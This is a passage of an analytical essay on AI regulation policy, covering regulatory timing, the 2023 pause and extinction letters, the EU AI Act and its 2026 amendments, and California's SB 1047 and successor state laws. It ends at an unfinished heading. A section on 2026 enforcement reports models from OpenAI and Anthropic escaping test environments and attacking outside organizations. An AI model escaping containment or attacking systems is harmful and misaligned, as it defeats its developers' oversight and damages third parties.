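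| Yearly growth | Harm becomes clear | Output that year | Last year the regulator can act | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | Year 4 | 8.0 | Year 3 | Too late |
| 50% | Year 6 | 7.6 | Year 5 | Too late |
| 40% | Year 6 | 5.4 | Year 6 | Just in time |
| 20% | Year 8 | 3.6 | Year 10 | In time |

If output doubles each year, the regulator learns of the harm four years sooner than it would at 20 percent growth, but can do nothing about it. The slower industry causes about as much harm before anyone notices, since it also has to produce at least 15 units first, but the regulator can then stop it.

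Slower growth is only one way for the regulator to get enough evidence while it can still act. The regulator could also learn from less output, perhaps through better testing, or stay strong enough to act against a larger industry. If the technology turns out to be harmless, slowing down means losing output for no safety benefit. After eight years the fast industry would have produced 255 units and the slow one only 16.5.

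### The case against acting early

A legislature that acts before it has evidence has to guess which harm will matter. Dickinson (2026), in *Law Proofing the Future*, argues that it will usually guess wrong. He draws on the economist Friedrich Hayek's point that much of the knowledge a good rule requires is scattered among millions of people, who discover what they want only by trying things. Researchers have studied alcohol for at least a century and still disagree about whether moderate drinking is harmful, and legislators know far less about AI tools that are a few years old.

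Political pressure can make lawmakers worse at guessing which risks need regulation. *An Instrument to Evaluate Governance Proposals* (2026) cites the legal scholar Cass Sunstein's warning that vivid risks attract too much regulation while others get too little. A legislature that hurries to respond to a viral scandal will probably write a narrow rule about that scandal.

Early rules can also protect the companies they are meant to restrain, since large companies can afford costs that smaller rivals cannot and have the lawyers and experts to shape the details. Like Callander, *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) predicts that leading AI companies will gain considerable political influence, but it argues against creating a central AI regulator because these companies could capture it.

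The benefits people lose because of a rule are harder to see than the harms they avoid. Gans cites a study that found a 35 percent fall in patents on medical implants after a possible extension of product liability. Nobody can identify the patients who would have received the missing devices. A bad rule may also last for decades, because opponents need Congress to repeal it and Congress struggles to pass laws.

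Dickinson would rather rely on general laws against fraud, negligence and other wrongs, which courts can apply to new products as cases arise. For example, consumer law already forbids deceptive business practices, so legislators don't need a special statute against websites designed to trick people into buying a subscription.

People who favor waiting for evidence have a good argument from recent history. In 2023 a public letter called for a pause of at least six months in training the most powerful AI systems. In *Technology Speed Limits*, Koh and Sanguanmoo (2026) favor limits on the pace of AI in principle, but they judge that the call looks premature in hindsight, because more powerful systems had not caused significant harm and building them had taught people a great deal.

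That record is weaker evidence about rare disasters. *Robust Technology Regulation* (2024), an earlier paper by the same two economists, warns of "weak optimism". A developer who sees no disaster becomes a little more confident each year and continues, even though the public, with the same evidence, would prefer to stop. This is most dangerous when harm comes all at once, as in an engineered pandemic, because the years before it look the same whether or not the technology is safe.

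Dickinson's case is persuasive for harms that courts can repair, but much less so for harms too large for any company to pay for. General law also has drawbacks. The fall in implant patents followed a change in liability, not a new licensing rule. And if large companies capture regulation, waiting until they are larger is unlikely to prevent it. Social media companies, for instance, were already very large when Congress began to seriously debate how to regulate them.

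People can see the same law as both too early and too late. In *Governing rapid technological change* (2025), a survey of experts on European AI policy, one participant noted that the EU's AI Act took years to draft but still struck many people as rushed. Most of the panel expected AI to outpace regulators over the next decade.

### Rules that can change with the evidence

Legislators can answer some of these objections by making early rules easier to correct, most simply by giving a rule an expiry date so that a mistaken rule ends by itself. But the rule may expire before the evidence arrives. In the example above, suppose a rule holds growth at 20 percent through year 5 and then expires, and output then doubles every year. The harm becomes clear in year 7, at an output of 8.3, and the regulator is again too late. The rule has added three years, which help only if someone uses them to learn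 more or to build a stronger regulator. To renew the rule, legislators would have to win the original fight again, against a larger industry.

Another approach is to require disclosure first and leave restrictions for later. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) recommends early transparency because it produces the evidence that later rules need. Companies may not volunteer much of that evidence. *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* (2026) found that businesses supplied no more technical information than other commenters in public comments to American federal agencies. If compulsory reports let the regulator in the example recognize the harm at a total output of 7 instead of 15, it would do so in year 3 of the doubling path, when it could still act.

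Small trials can produce evidence as well. In *The Right Way to Regulate AI* (2024), Gans recommends them over a pause. Such trials already take place in "regulatory sandboxes", where companies test products under supervision with some rules relaxed. Britain's financial regulator opened the first in 2016, and more than 70 jurisdictions had them by the early 2020s, according to *Operationalising AI Regulatory Sandboxes* (2025). But a trial with a thousand users cannot show what happens when everyone has the product, and a report about a dangerous model does not stop anyone from releasing it.

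A trigger agreed in advance goes further, because it commits the government to a response before anyone knows which companies it will hurt. A law might say that if a model can help a novice make a biological weapon, its developer must stop until it has working safeguards. Koh and Sanguanmoo give a mathematical argument for a related rule, an "adaptive speed limit". The regulator caps how far a company may scale up its technology in each period and changes the cap as it learns more. A company pays nothing extra if it stays below the cap, and it can slow down if it discovers a problem. The penalty for exceeding the cap is high enough to deter even a company whose private information makes it optimistic. They prove that, in their model, this rule gives the best guaranteed result whatever the company may be learning in private, and that the regulator would have no reason to abandon it later.

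That second proof applies only to a regulator who cares solely about the public's welfare, so it does not cover a legislator who needs donations. Koh and Sanguanmoo leave open who should set the limits and how to enforce them, and the 2026 proposal to slow frontier AI raises the same questions. Companies may dispute whether a model has reached a trigger, particularly if they run the tests themselves. A trigger for one danger will also miss other dangers that nobody thought of.

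A trigger does have one political advantage. Once it is law, the industry has to persuade Congress to change it, whereas without a trigger the regulator has to persuade Congress to act. Dickinson counts the difficulty of repeal as a drawback, but it also makes the commitment credible. A rule that is hard to remove when it is merely inconvenient will also be hard to correct when it is wrong, unless someone legislators trust decides which it is.

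Callander suggests giving that job to an independent agency before the industry becomes too strong, because the Senate's 60-vote threshold would then help protect the agency's powers. He admits that the industry might capture the agency. He also suggests keeping the companies with the most money separate from those with the most jobs and public goodwill, so that no single group has everything it needs to win in politics. Rival companies might then reveal one another's risks when they lobby. But he also cites his finding with Li that more competition makes it harder for a regulator to get companies to reveal what they know about harm. Dividing the industry could therefore strengthen a regulator but leave it less informed about when to act.

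## How extinction warnings rose and fell on the international agenda, 2023 to 2026

In 2023 several governments began to act on frontier AI before it had caused any disaster. By early 2025 most of them were talking about investment instead. Some of the agencies and rules from 2023 survived, and one of those agencies has since gained the power to fine companies.

The burst of attention started with a product release rather than an accident. OpenAI released ChatGPT on November 30, 2022, and analysts at the bank UBS estimated that it reached 100 million monthly users two months later. Anyone could try it and post the results. In March 2023 OpenAI released a more capable model, GPT-4, and the warnings began within days.

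### Two warnings in ten weeks

The first was the Future of Life Institute's *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023), an open letter dated March 22. The institute, a nonprofit concerned with large-scale risks from technology, wanted all AI companies to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months, and governments to impose a moratorium if they refused. It also wanted new regulators, tracking of large pools of computing power, watermarks on AI content, outside audits and liability for harm. The letter mentions propaganda, lost jobs and "loss of control of our civilization", but not extinction by name.

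The letter circulated among experts before it reached social media. The institute's staff wrote it in consultation with the computer scientists Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, among others, and before publication asked hundreds of researchers and people in the industry to sign. Then someone shared the text on social media before the embargo ended, and people added false names to the list, as the institute admitted in its *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023). Fortune (2023) counted more than 1,100 signers on March 29, among them Elon Musk and the Apple cofounder Steve Wozniak. The institute's page now lists 31,810.

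Nobody seems to have measured whether the ranking algorithm on Twitter, which Musk owned, helped the letter spread. The letter's famous signatories and newspaper coverage could alone explain its reach.

A small survey suggests that the letter reflected general unease among experts more than support for its main demand, a six-month pause. For *Why They're Worried*, a student project at MIT, Struckman and Kupiec (2023) emailed 143 early signers and got 37 replies. Almost none of those who replied had much hope of a pause, and most did not expect the apocalyptic scenarios in the letter. They mainly wanted developers, regulators and the public to pay attention. One, the computer scientist Moshe Vardi, signed even though he "disagreed with almost every line". These respondents may not represent other signers.

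The second warning was a single sentence that the Center for AI Safety, a California nonprofit, released on May 30. It called reducing the risk of extinction from AI a global priority, alongside pandemics and nuclear war. According to Goudarzi (2023), more than 350 people signed, including Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Geoffrey Hinton, one of the field's most respected researchers. Altman had not signed the pause letter, but the new statement was easier for a chief executive to sign because it did not ask companies to take any specific action.

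### Critics on both sides

The angriest replies to the pause letter came from Timnit Gebru, Emily Bender, Angelina McMillan-Major and Margaret Mitchell, whose well-known paper on the dangers of large language models the letter had cited. They agreed with some of its recommendations, such as watermarks, but objected to its "fearmongering and AI hype", according to Fox Business' *Tech experts slam letter calling for AI pause that cited their research*. DAIR's *Statement from the listed authors of Stochastic Parrots* argues that the harms of AI are already here and result from what people and companies choose to do with it. In their view, talk of powerful digital minds draws attention away from the companies.

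Shiri Dori-Hacohen, another researcher cited in the letter, also objected to it. She had argued that present-day AI could worsen existential risks such as nuclear war, even without reaching human-level intelligence. Reuters' *AI experts disown Musk-backed campaign citing their research* also quotes Dan Hendrycks, the director of the Center for AI Safety, who defended the letter, arguing that unlikely events can still be devastating.

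Other critics suspected the signers' motives. Spinellis pointed out in *The hypocritical call to pause giant AI* that a pause on anything stronger than GPT-4 would hold back OpenAI while its rivals caught up, and some signers worked for those rivals. Musk, whose foundation was a major donor to the institute, had registered a new AI company, xAI, that same month. The institute's president, Max Tegmark, told Reuters that Musk had no role in drafting the letter, which answers the charge against the institute but doesn't address Musk's own motives for signing.

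The AI researchers Yann LeCun and Andrew Ng argued that a pause would block useful research to prevent a danger that was still speculative. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who had warned about AI for two decades, refused to sign the pause letter because he thought six months was far too little. He wrote in *Time* that governments should shut down large training runs indefinitely.

### What governments did in 2023

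Britain acted first. Its prime minister, Rishi Sunak, met the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic on May 24. After the extinction statement, he told the public that the government was looking at the risk very carefully, and a week later he announced a summit, which took place at Bletchley Park on November 1 and 2. The European Union and 28 countries, including the United States and China, signed a declaration there that frontier AI could cause serious or even catastrophic harm. They also commissioned a scientific review led by Bengio, which became the *International AI Safety Report*. Sunak turned a task force into the AI Safety Institute, which would test advanced models but had no legal power to demand access to them or stop their release.

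President Biden signed an executive order on October 30, two days before the summit. Using the Defense Production Act of 1950, he required companies to tell the government when they trained a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations and to share the results of their safety tests. This was close to the tracking proposed in the pause letter. Most of the order concerned other subjects, such as discrimination, privacy and jobs, which the White House had been working on since before ChatGPT's release, so some kind of order was likely even without the letters. The letters may have influenced the reporting rule, but the timing alone does not prove it.

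The evidence of influence is better for the EU's AI Act. The European Commission, the EU's executive, proposed the law in 2021 with rules based on how AI systems were used, which were stricter for a hiring tool than for a spam filter. European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025) recounts that the Parliament and the Council, which represents the national governments, later added a chapter on general-purpose models. The Council already had a short clause on such systems by December 2022, before either letter. But in April 2023 a dozen members of the Parliament who were working on the Act published their own letter, an unusual case of legislators acknowledging such an influence in writing. They found parts of the pause letter alarmist but agreed with its main message and promised rules for very powerful AI.

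ChatGPT alone might have been enough to prompt the EU AI Act's chapter on general-purpose models, since a law that regulated AI by its use had no obvious place for a product with thousands of uses. The chapter nearly failed in November 2023, about two weeks after the Bletchley summit, when France, Germany and Italy proposed replacing binding rules for these models with codes of conduct. The French company Mistral had lobbied against binding rules, which it saw as a threat to European developers. The final Act kept the binding rules. All providers of general-purpose models must document how they built them. Providers of models that pose "systemic risk", which the Act presumes of any model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations, must also test for dangers, reduce them and report serious incidents.

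### Four weeks in early 2025

Donald Trump revoked Biden's order on January 20, 2025, the day he took office. His party had promised this in its platform the previous July, calling the order a hindrance to innovation. The revocation also ended the order's reporting rule for large training runs.

On the same day, the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a model that anyone could download and that came close to the best American ones on some tests. It got little attention outside the field at first. A week later, DeepSeek's app was the most downloaded free app in Apple's American store, and the chipmaker Nvidia lost almost $600 billion in market value in one day. Trump called it a wake-up call for American industry. Many people concluded that the United States could not risk slowing down, but Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, thought R1 was a reason for stricter controls on chip exports,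 and some safety researchers worried that DeepSeek could never withdraw the model.

Trump signed the repeal a week before the DeepSeek panic, so DeepSeek cannot explain it. The panic also came too late to explain the agenda of the next major summit, held in Paris on February 10 and 11. In 2024, the French hosts had already begun planning an "AI Action Summit", with jobs, public services and access to AI among its themes. But DeepSeek did give the politicians in Paris an argument they were glad to use. President Macron announced €109 billion of investment in French AI, and the Commission announced a plan to raise €200 billion. Vice President JD Vance told the audience that nobody would win the AI future "by hand-wringing about safety". About sixty countries, but not the United States or Britain, signed a declaration on inclusive and sustainable AI that had much less about catastrophic risk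 than the Bletchley text.

Three days later Britain renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. The government said the institute would concentrate on crime and national security, including the use of AI to make weapons and carry out cyberattacks, and would not work on bias or free speech. The change was smaller than the new name suggests, because the institute kept its staff, continued to test frontier models, and had already worked on weapons and cyberattacks. In June 2025 the United States also dropped "safety" from the name of its institute, created in 2023, and renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation.

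### What the EU changed in the AI Act

The Commission proposed its amendments, the Digital Omnibus on AI, on November 19, 2025. Talks between the Parliament and the Council failed in April 2026 but produced an agreement in May, according to SCL's *European Parliament and Council of the EU agree Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). The Parliament approved the agreement on June 16 by 423 votes to 57, with 174 abstentions. The amendments took effect on July 27, six days before many of the original rules would have begun to apply.

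| Part of the Act | Original start | Start after the amendment |
|---|---|---|
| Stand-alone high-risk systems, such as hiring or credit scoring | August 2, 2026 | December 2, 2027 |
| High-risk AI inside regulated products, such as lifts or toys | August 2, 2027 | August 2, 2028 |
| Machine-readable labels for AI content, from systems already on sale by August 2, 2026 | August 2, 2026 | December 2, 2026 |
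| Ban on AI that makes sexual images without consent or child abuse material | None | December 2, 2026 |
| Duties for general-purpose models | August 2, 2025 | Unchanged |
| Fines for providers of general-purpose models | August 2, 2026 | Unchanged |

The EU also narrowed the rules for high-risk systems. According to the European Parliament's *Simplification of the implementation of harmonised rules on artificial intelligence* (2026), an AI feature that only assists users or improves performance no longer automatically counts as high-risk if its failure would not endanger anyone. Machinery that contains AI has to meet only the machinery safety rules. The amendment also simplifies registration for all companies and gives small ones priority in trials run by the AI Office, the Commission body that supervises general-purpose models.

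The amendment left the rules that apply most directly to frontier AI unchanged. The law firm DLA Piper described it as neither a suspension of the Act nor wholesale deregulation. The AI Office gained authority, since it now has sole responsibility for most AI products that a company builds on its own general-purpose model, and it can inspect premises. The amendment delayed rules about hiring software, exams and medical devices, and this delay is mostly what people are describing when they say that Europe abandoned AI safety in 2026. Raposo (2026), who thinks the Act regulates too much, complained in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* that the changes were largely cosmetic and had only given Brussels more time.

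### The first test of the surviving rules

Since August 2, 2026, the European Commission has been able to evaluate general-purpose models, restrict access to them and fine their providers up to 3 percent of worldwide turnover or €15 million (Stan, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*, 2026). The unit that evaluates models had only 36 staff when these powers took effect (Stan, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*, 2026).

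In July OpenAI had already disclosed the first serious case, in which its models escaped a test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. Anthropic reported that its model Claude had reached the internet during testing and attacked three organizations. The Chinese business journalist 高 (2026) writes in *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* that Brando Benifei, one of the Parliament's lead negotiators on the Act, complained that the EU had learned of the OpenAI breach from a company blog post.

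The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information to model providers on August 24, three weeks after it gained the power to enforce the rules (Mätzler, *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*). On September 11 a Commission spokesman said that providers should get their house in order and that the EU could "even recall AI models" in extreme cases. The Commission had never before publicly raised a recall in connection with specific incidents, according to Cornelißen (2026) in *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*. In October the Commission sent OpenAI and Anthropic requests about the breaches. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026), published by the Future of Life Institute, reported that by late November the Commission was also asking the two companies how they had changed their safety practices and whether new models were becoming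 harder to monitor.

*EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) cited a Bloomberg report, based on unnamed sources, that in early December the Commission was preparing formal investigations of both companies. Officially, the Commission had only sent questions and was assessing the answers.

An investigation could fail because the Act exempts research, and both breaches happened during tests. The Commission might argue that the companies failed to assess the risks of their internal research properly, but legal experts have questioned whether the Act covers such research. A model that escapes its developers' control may well do so before release. If the exemption covers such cases, the strongest surviving rules would not apply to the danger that most worried the signers of the 2023 warnings.

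### Did the public lose interest?

This history broadly resembles Downs's cycle of alarm, recognition of the sacrifices required, and declining interest. Governments made ambitious promises in 2023 and noticed in 2024 and 2025 what they might lose by being cautious, but the agencies they had set up kept working. Downs also expected interest to revive occasionally, and the breaches of July 2026 and the renewed warnings that September would fit that pattern.

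Public opinion fits the cycle much less well. In Pew Research Center surveys, the share of American adults who were more concerned than excited about AI rose from 38 percent in 2022 to 52 percent in 2023, and was still 50 percent in 2025. A 2025 statement from the Future of Life Institute calling for a ban on developing superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, has 134,015 signatures, more than four times as many as the pause letter. Neither figure measures how important people consider the issue relative to others, and signing a statement takes only a few seconds. Still, politicians seem to have moved away from the subject while the public remained uneasy, and there is little sign here that they did so because the public got bored.

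The change of government best explains the shift in the United States. The Republicans promised to repeal Biden's executive order on AI six months before Trump did so on his first day in office. If the Democrats had won, the order would very probably have survived regardless of public attention. A change of government explains less in Britain, where Labour won the 2024 election after promising binding rules for the companies building the most powerful models, but then delayed the bill and published a plan for AI-led growth.

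European worries about competitiveness also predated 2025. France, Germany and Italy had raised them in 2023, when attention to extinction warnings was at its height, but lost. The worries later gained more support. In September 2024 Mario Draghi, the former head of the European Central Bank, published a report for the Commission on Europe's weak growth that criticized the burden of EU technology rules. After that, the Commission presented much of its program, including the AI amendments, as simplification.

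Lobbying explains some of the result, but companies did not get everything they wanted. In July 2025 more than forty European firms, including Airbus and Mistral, asked for a two-year pause that would also have covered the rules for general-purpose models. The Commission let those rules start on time a month later. The delays it proposed that November applied mainly to the high-risk rules, and there was also a practical reason for them. Companies were supposed to use technical standards to show that they complied, but the bodies writing the standards missed deadlines in April and August 2025. The first standard appeared in October 2026, according to European Parliament Research. National governments were late too, and 高 reported that by March 2026 only eight had told the Commission which office to contact. The missing standards can explain why the EU moved the dates but not why it also exempted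 some products, so competitiveness and lobbying probably account for the exemptions.

The absence of a disaster is harder to assess because it would have helped every one of these causes. A visible catastrophe in 2024 would have made Trump's repeal and the Paris agenda much more awkward. Phillip Isola, an MIT researcher who signed the pause letter, told Struckman and Kupiec that a common view among his colleagues was that "you need the first catastrophe to regulate it". The EU's recent behavior partly supports that view, since its threats of a recall followed real breaches. But legislators had already written the power to recall a model into the Act in 2024 and set the date on which it would take effect, so officials did not have to win a new vote while people were alarmed.

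No government imposed the proposed pause on AI development. Among the measures that governments did adopt, the main difference between those that survived and those that did not was how easily they could be undone. Biden's reporting rule rested on an executive order, which a later president could revoke alone. The EU's duties for general-purpose models are in a law that only the Parliament and the Council can change. The British institute has no such protection, but its technical expertise was useful to the government both before and after it was renamed. The scientific review from Bletchley continues as an annual report. The summits also continued, though the Indian hosts called the 2026 meeting the "AI Impact Summit".

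### Should advocates lead with extinction?

People who want stricter rules for frontier AI still disagree about whether to mention extinction first. In 2023 the main objection was that extinction warnings distract from present harms. The political scientists Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi tested this in experiments with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain. Those who read about existential risks became more worried about catastrophe but no less worried about immediate harms such as bias and misinformation.

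A newer objection is that extinction warnings do not move people to act. In March 2026 the Social Change Lab, a British research group, randomly assigned 3,467 British adults to read about different AI harms and measured their willingness to act. On the group's index of willingness, environmental damage scored 100, job losses 58 and extinction 14. Anger was the only emotion that predicted action, and people may find it easier to be angry about a data center that takes a town's water than about human extinction. More than a quarter of the participants signed a real petition for AI regulation, so the study measured more than stated intentions, though signing a petition takes little effort.

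Advocates who lead with extinction can reply that they are often trying to persuade politicians rather than the public. The campaign group ControlAI has used the message to win the backing of more than a hundred British parliamentarians with a very small team. The events of 2023 partly support these advocates. The extinction statement led to hardly any public protest, but within ten days the British prime minister, Rishi Sunak, had responded to it and announced a summit. However, the few officials this approach convinces can lose their jobs. Sunak was out of office by July 2024 and Biden by January 2025, and few voters punished their successors for dropping the subject.

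Leading with a nearer harm has a different problem, because legislators may fix that harm and stop. The EU's amendment banned apps that make fake nude images, but the ban won't help anyone find out whether a model can escape its developers. A campaign about children or jobs could ask for measures that help with both kinds of danger, such as compulsory incident reports and access for outside testers. Hoes and Gilardi's result suggests that advocates could also mention extinction without making people care less about nearer harms. But their experiments measured what people worry about, and the two kinds of harm may still compete in a parliament, which has time for only a few AI bills.

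## California's vetoed AI safety bill and the narrower state laws that followed

In August 2024 California's legislature passed Senate Bill 1047, which aimed to prevent AI catastrophes. Most earlier state AI laws dealt with what AI systems produce, such as misleading or discriminatory output, but SB 1047 dealt mainly with how companies develop the models. Carnegie Endowment (2024) judged it more controversial than any other state's effort to regulate AI. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on September 29, 2024. Exactly one year later he signed a weaker bill by the same senator, and New York and Illinois then adopted closely related laws.

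### What SB 1047 required

Scott Wiener, a Democrat who represents San Francisco in the state senate, published an outline of the bill in September 2023, six months after the pause letter, and introduced it the following February. The final version of the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024) covered models whose training took more than 10²⁶ computing operations and cost more than $100 million. It also covered models made by fine-tuning, or further training, a covered model, if the fine-tuning took at least 3 × 10²⁵ operations and cost more than $10 million.

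The bill aimed to prevent "critical harm", which included mass casualties from a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, and mass casualties or at least $500 million of damage from cyberattacks on critical infrastructure. The term also covered equally large harm from a model that acted with little human oversight and did something that would be a serious crime if a person did it. It excluded harm from information that an ordinary person could find elsewhere.

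Under the bill, before training a model, a developer had to secure it against theft, be able to shut it down, and write a safety protocol explaining how the company would test for critical harms. It also had to publish a redacted copy of the protocol. Before release, the developer had to carry out the tests, keep records detailed enough for others to repeat the tests, and take reasonable care to add safeguards. It could not release a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. From 2026, an outside auditor would check compliance every year, and the developer would have 72 hours to report a safety incident to the state's attorney general. Developers did not need a license. They judged the risk themselves, and the attorney general could challenge that judgment in court.

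If a violation killed or injured someone, damaged property or posed an imminent threat to public safety, the penalty could reach 10 percent of the cost of the computing power used in training, and 30 percent for later violations. If that computing power cost $100 million, the penalties could be up to $10 million and $30 million, on top of any damages. According to Brookings' *Misrepresentations of California's AI safety bill* (2024), the attorney general could sue only once critical harm had happened or was imminent. The bill's text is slightly broader, since it lists court orders as a remedy without that condition. Still, a company that merely skipped its tests would not have faced these penalties.

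The bill had started out stricter. The first version required developers to determine whether they could reasonably believe that a model had no hazardous capability and would not come close to having one, according to Foley & Lardner's *California proposes the Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Systems*. LegiScan's *Bill Texts* shows that the legislature amended the bill at least six times between May and August. It replaced a planned regulatory division with a smaller expert board and, at Anthropic's request, removed most of the attorney general's power to punish careless safety practices before they caused harm. Brookings considered this last change the most significant amendment and thought it greatly weakened the bill's protections.

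### Three claims about the bill

The public fight took place in open letters, podcasts, a website and many social media posts. The most vocal opponents were Andreessen Horowitz, a venture capital firm with investments in nearly 100 AI companies, and Y Combinator, which funds and advises startups. Wiener told Fortune (2024) that he "did not appreciate how toxic the division is".

The claim about jail came from a Y Combinator letter, signed by dozens of founders, which warned that developers "could go to jail simply for failing to anticipate misuse". At the time, the bill required developers to certify statements about a model's risks under penalty of perjury. In *Response to inaccurate, inflammatory statements by Y Combinator & a16z* (Wiener, 2024), the senator correctly replied that honest mistakes and wrong predictions are not perjury, which in California means willfully stating something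 one knows to be false. Andreessen Horowitz (2024) then argued more carefully that executives would have to guess which remote dangers to mention, and that their lawyers would tell them to list everything, which would make the statements less informative. The final version of the bill replaced perjury with the ordinary civil penalties for lying to the state.

The claim that the bill would end open models had a stronger basis. Anyone can download and modify an open model, and its developer cannot switch off a copy on someone else's computer. Fei-Fei Li, a prominent AI researcher at Stanford, argued that the shutdown requirement would therefore end open-source AI. Wiener had already amended the bill to apply the requirement to copies and modified versions only while the developer controlled them. But the June text still required a shutdown capability for "a covered model" without that limit,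 so Li's reading was understandable. The August amendments corrected the wording.

Opponents also claimed the bill would regulate startups. Andreessen Horowitz wrote that anyone who modified a covered model in any way would be subject to the law. The bill put its main duties on developers, and a company that modified someone else's model counted as a developer only if its fine-tuning was very large and expensive. Andreessen Horowitz was right that some startups raise more than $100 million to train models, but a company that can spend that much on one model can probably afford to test it.

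Wiener's account was not fully accurate either. He wrote in July that the attorney general could sue only if a catastrophe occurred, but Brookings found that the bill still allowed suits over negligent practices before any harm at the time. He also argued that companies could not escape the bill by leaving California, because it applied to any developer doing business there. Andreessen Horowitz pointed out that the bill contained no such wording, and the definition of a developer in the final text has none.

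These claims probably changed the bill. Critics had said that developers would have to guarantee the safety of every possible use. The bill asked for "reasonable assurance" and stated that this did not mean certainty. Brookings thinks the misreading still helped persuade legislators to replace that standard with "reasonable care", which is likely less demanding. The rewritten passages match the complaints, which is better evidence of influence than timing alone. The match is not evidence about engagement ranking, because the same complaints also reached legislators through letters and lobbyists.

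### Objections that did not depend on misreading it

There was no agreed way to test for the dangers the bill covered. *California's Proposed AI Safety Law Puts Developers at Risk* asked how developers could know which protections were "appropriate" when leading researchers disagreed. Supporters answered that courts have applied the standard of reasonable care for centuries. But a standard that helps a judge after an accident gives engineers little guidance on how to prevent one.

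The shutdown amendments did not settle whether developers would be liable when other people misused their open models. Representative Zoe Lofgren argued in a letter published by House Science Committee Democrats that such liability would make companies stop releasing open models. Brookings thought this could happen with dangerous models, because people could strip the safeguards from leading open models in 45 minutes for less than $2.50, and a jury might find such a release careless. Supporters of the bill could accept that result, since a company that cannot prevent misuse of a dangerous model arguably should not release it. But it would also hurt small companies and university researchers who depend on free models.

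Lofgren also objected that the bill focused on hypothetical risks instead of harms that Californians already faced. Wiener told KQED that people were already trying to shut down electric grids and build chemical weapons, and that the question was whether AI would make this easier. His answer shows that some people have the motive, but not how much a model would help them, which the required tests would have measured.

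Andreessen Horowitz argued that the Constitution bars one state from burdening national commerce for little local benefit. No court has ruled on that argument for this bill. The firm also argued that existing law prohibits attacks with weapons of mass destruction, but those laws penalize the attacker and are not safety-based policy.

### Why Newsom vetoed it

Newsom faced pressure from both sides. OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed the bill, and eight Democratic members of Congress from California wrote to ask him to veto it if it passed. Nancy Pelosi, the former House speaker, called it "well-intentioned but ill informed". The members' letter contained at least one mistake. According to *Setting the Record Straight*, a reply by the bill's supporters, the members claimed that developers would have to follow federal testing guidance that did not yet exist. The final bill only required developers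 to consider such guidance, and the government had published some in July.

Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and Elon Musk supported the bill. Anthropic wrote that the amended bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs. More than a hundred actors, directors and musicians asked Newsom to sign it. Polls that supporters commissioned found large majorities in favor, but a poll for the California Chamber of Commerce, which described the bill much less favorably, found more opposition than support. Most respondents had probably never heard of the bill, so these polls are weak evidence of how much the public cared about it.

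In his *SB 1047 Veto Message*, Newsom (2024) objected to the bill's design. He argued that covering only the largest and most expensive models could give the public "a false sense of security", because smaller, specialized models might turn out equally dangerous. He also objected that the bill ignored whether a company used a model in a high-risk setting. He wanted rules based on evidence about how AI systems were developing. But he agreed that the state could not wait for a catastrophe and accepted that California might have to act without Congress.

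The law Newsom signed a year later suggests that these reasons don't fully explain the veto. Like the vetoed bill, SB 53 starts at 10²⁶ operations and ignores where a model is used, and it concentrates its duties even more on the biggest companies. But it drops most of the earlier bill's burden. Twelve days before the veto, Newsom had publicly worried about a chilling effect on open-source developers. He left that concern out of his veto message, but opened it by noting that California was home to 32 of the world's 50 leading AI companies.

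Many people attributed the veto to Newsom's national ambitions. State law barred him from a third term as governor, and commentators already expected him to run for president in 2028. A presidential candidate needs donors and allies such as Pelosi, and voters rarely reward politicians for preventing harm. This explanation is plausible, but no direct evidence supports it, and he had the same ambitions when he signed SB 53. The simpler explanation is that signing SB 1047 would have antagonized companies important to the state's economy, while SB 53 required little that they weren't already doing.

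### The laws that followed

When he vetoed the bill, Newsom announced a group of experts to advise the state, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Gov. Gavin Newsom vetoes AI safety bill opposed by Silicon Valley* (2024). Li, who had opposed SB 1047, helped lead the group. Its 2025 report recommended transparency first, and the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) cites that report. Anthropic supported SB 53, but the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee recorded opposition from several business groups.

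New York's legislature passed Assembly member Alex Bores's RAISE Act in June 2025. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it that December after negotiating changes, which became law in March 2026 as the New York State Senate's *S. 8828*. Illinois governor JB Pritzker signed SB 315 on July 6, 2026. The Illinois column below is based on Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* and the Illinois Senate GOP's *New law establishes AI safety and transparency standards* (2026).

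| | SB 1047 (vetoed) | SB 53, California | RAISE Act, New York | SB 315, Illinois |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coverage | Models trained with over 10²⁶ operations, at a cost above $100 million | Models trained with over 10²⁶ operations; most duties only for companies with yearly revenue above $500 million | As SB 53 | Closely follows SB 53 |
| Main duties | Test before release; be able to shut down; do not release if the risk is unreasonable | Publish a safety framework and follow it; publish risk assessments for new models | As SB 53, plus a disclosure statement to the state every two years | Publish a safety framework; send the state summaries of risks from internal use |
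| Incident reports | Within 72 hours | Within 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in danger | Within 72 hours, or 24 hours if lives are in danger | Within 72 hours |
| Outside audits | Yearly from 2026 | None | None | Yearly from 2028 |
| Liability | Attorney general could seek damages, penalties and court orders | Attorney general can seek penalties | Attorney general can seek penalties; no private lawsuits | Attorney general can seek penalties; no private lawsuits |
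| Maximum penalty | 10 percent of the training run's computing cost, then 30 percent, if harm occurs or is imminent | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million | $1 million, then $3 million |
| Start | Never | January 2026 | January 2027 | January 2027; some duties 2028 |

### Learning or dilution

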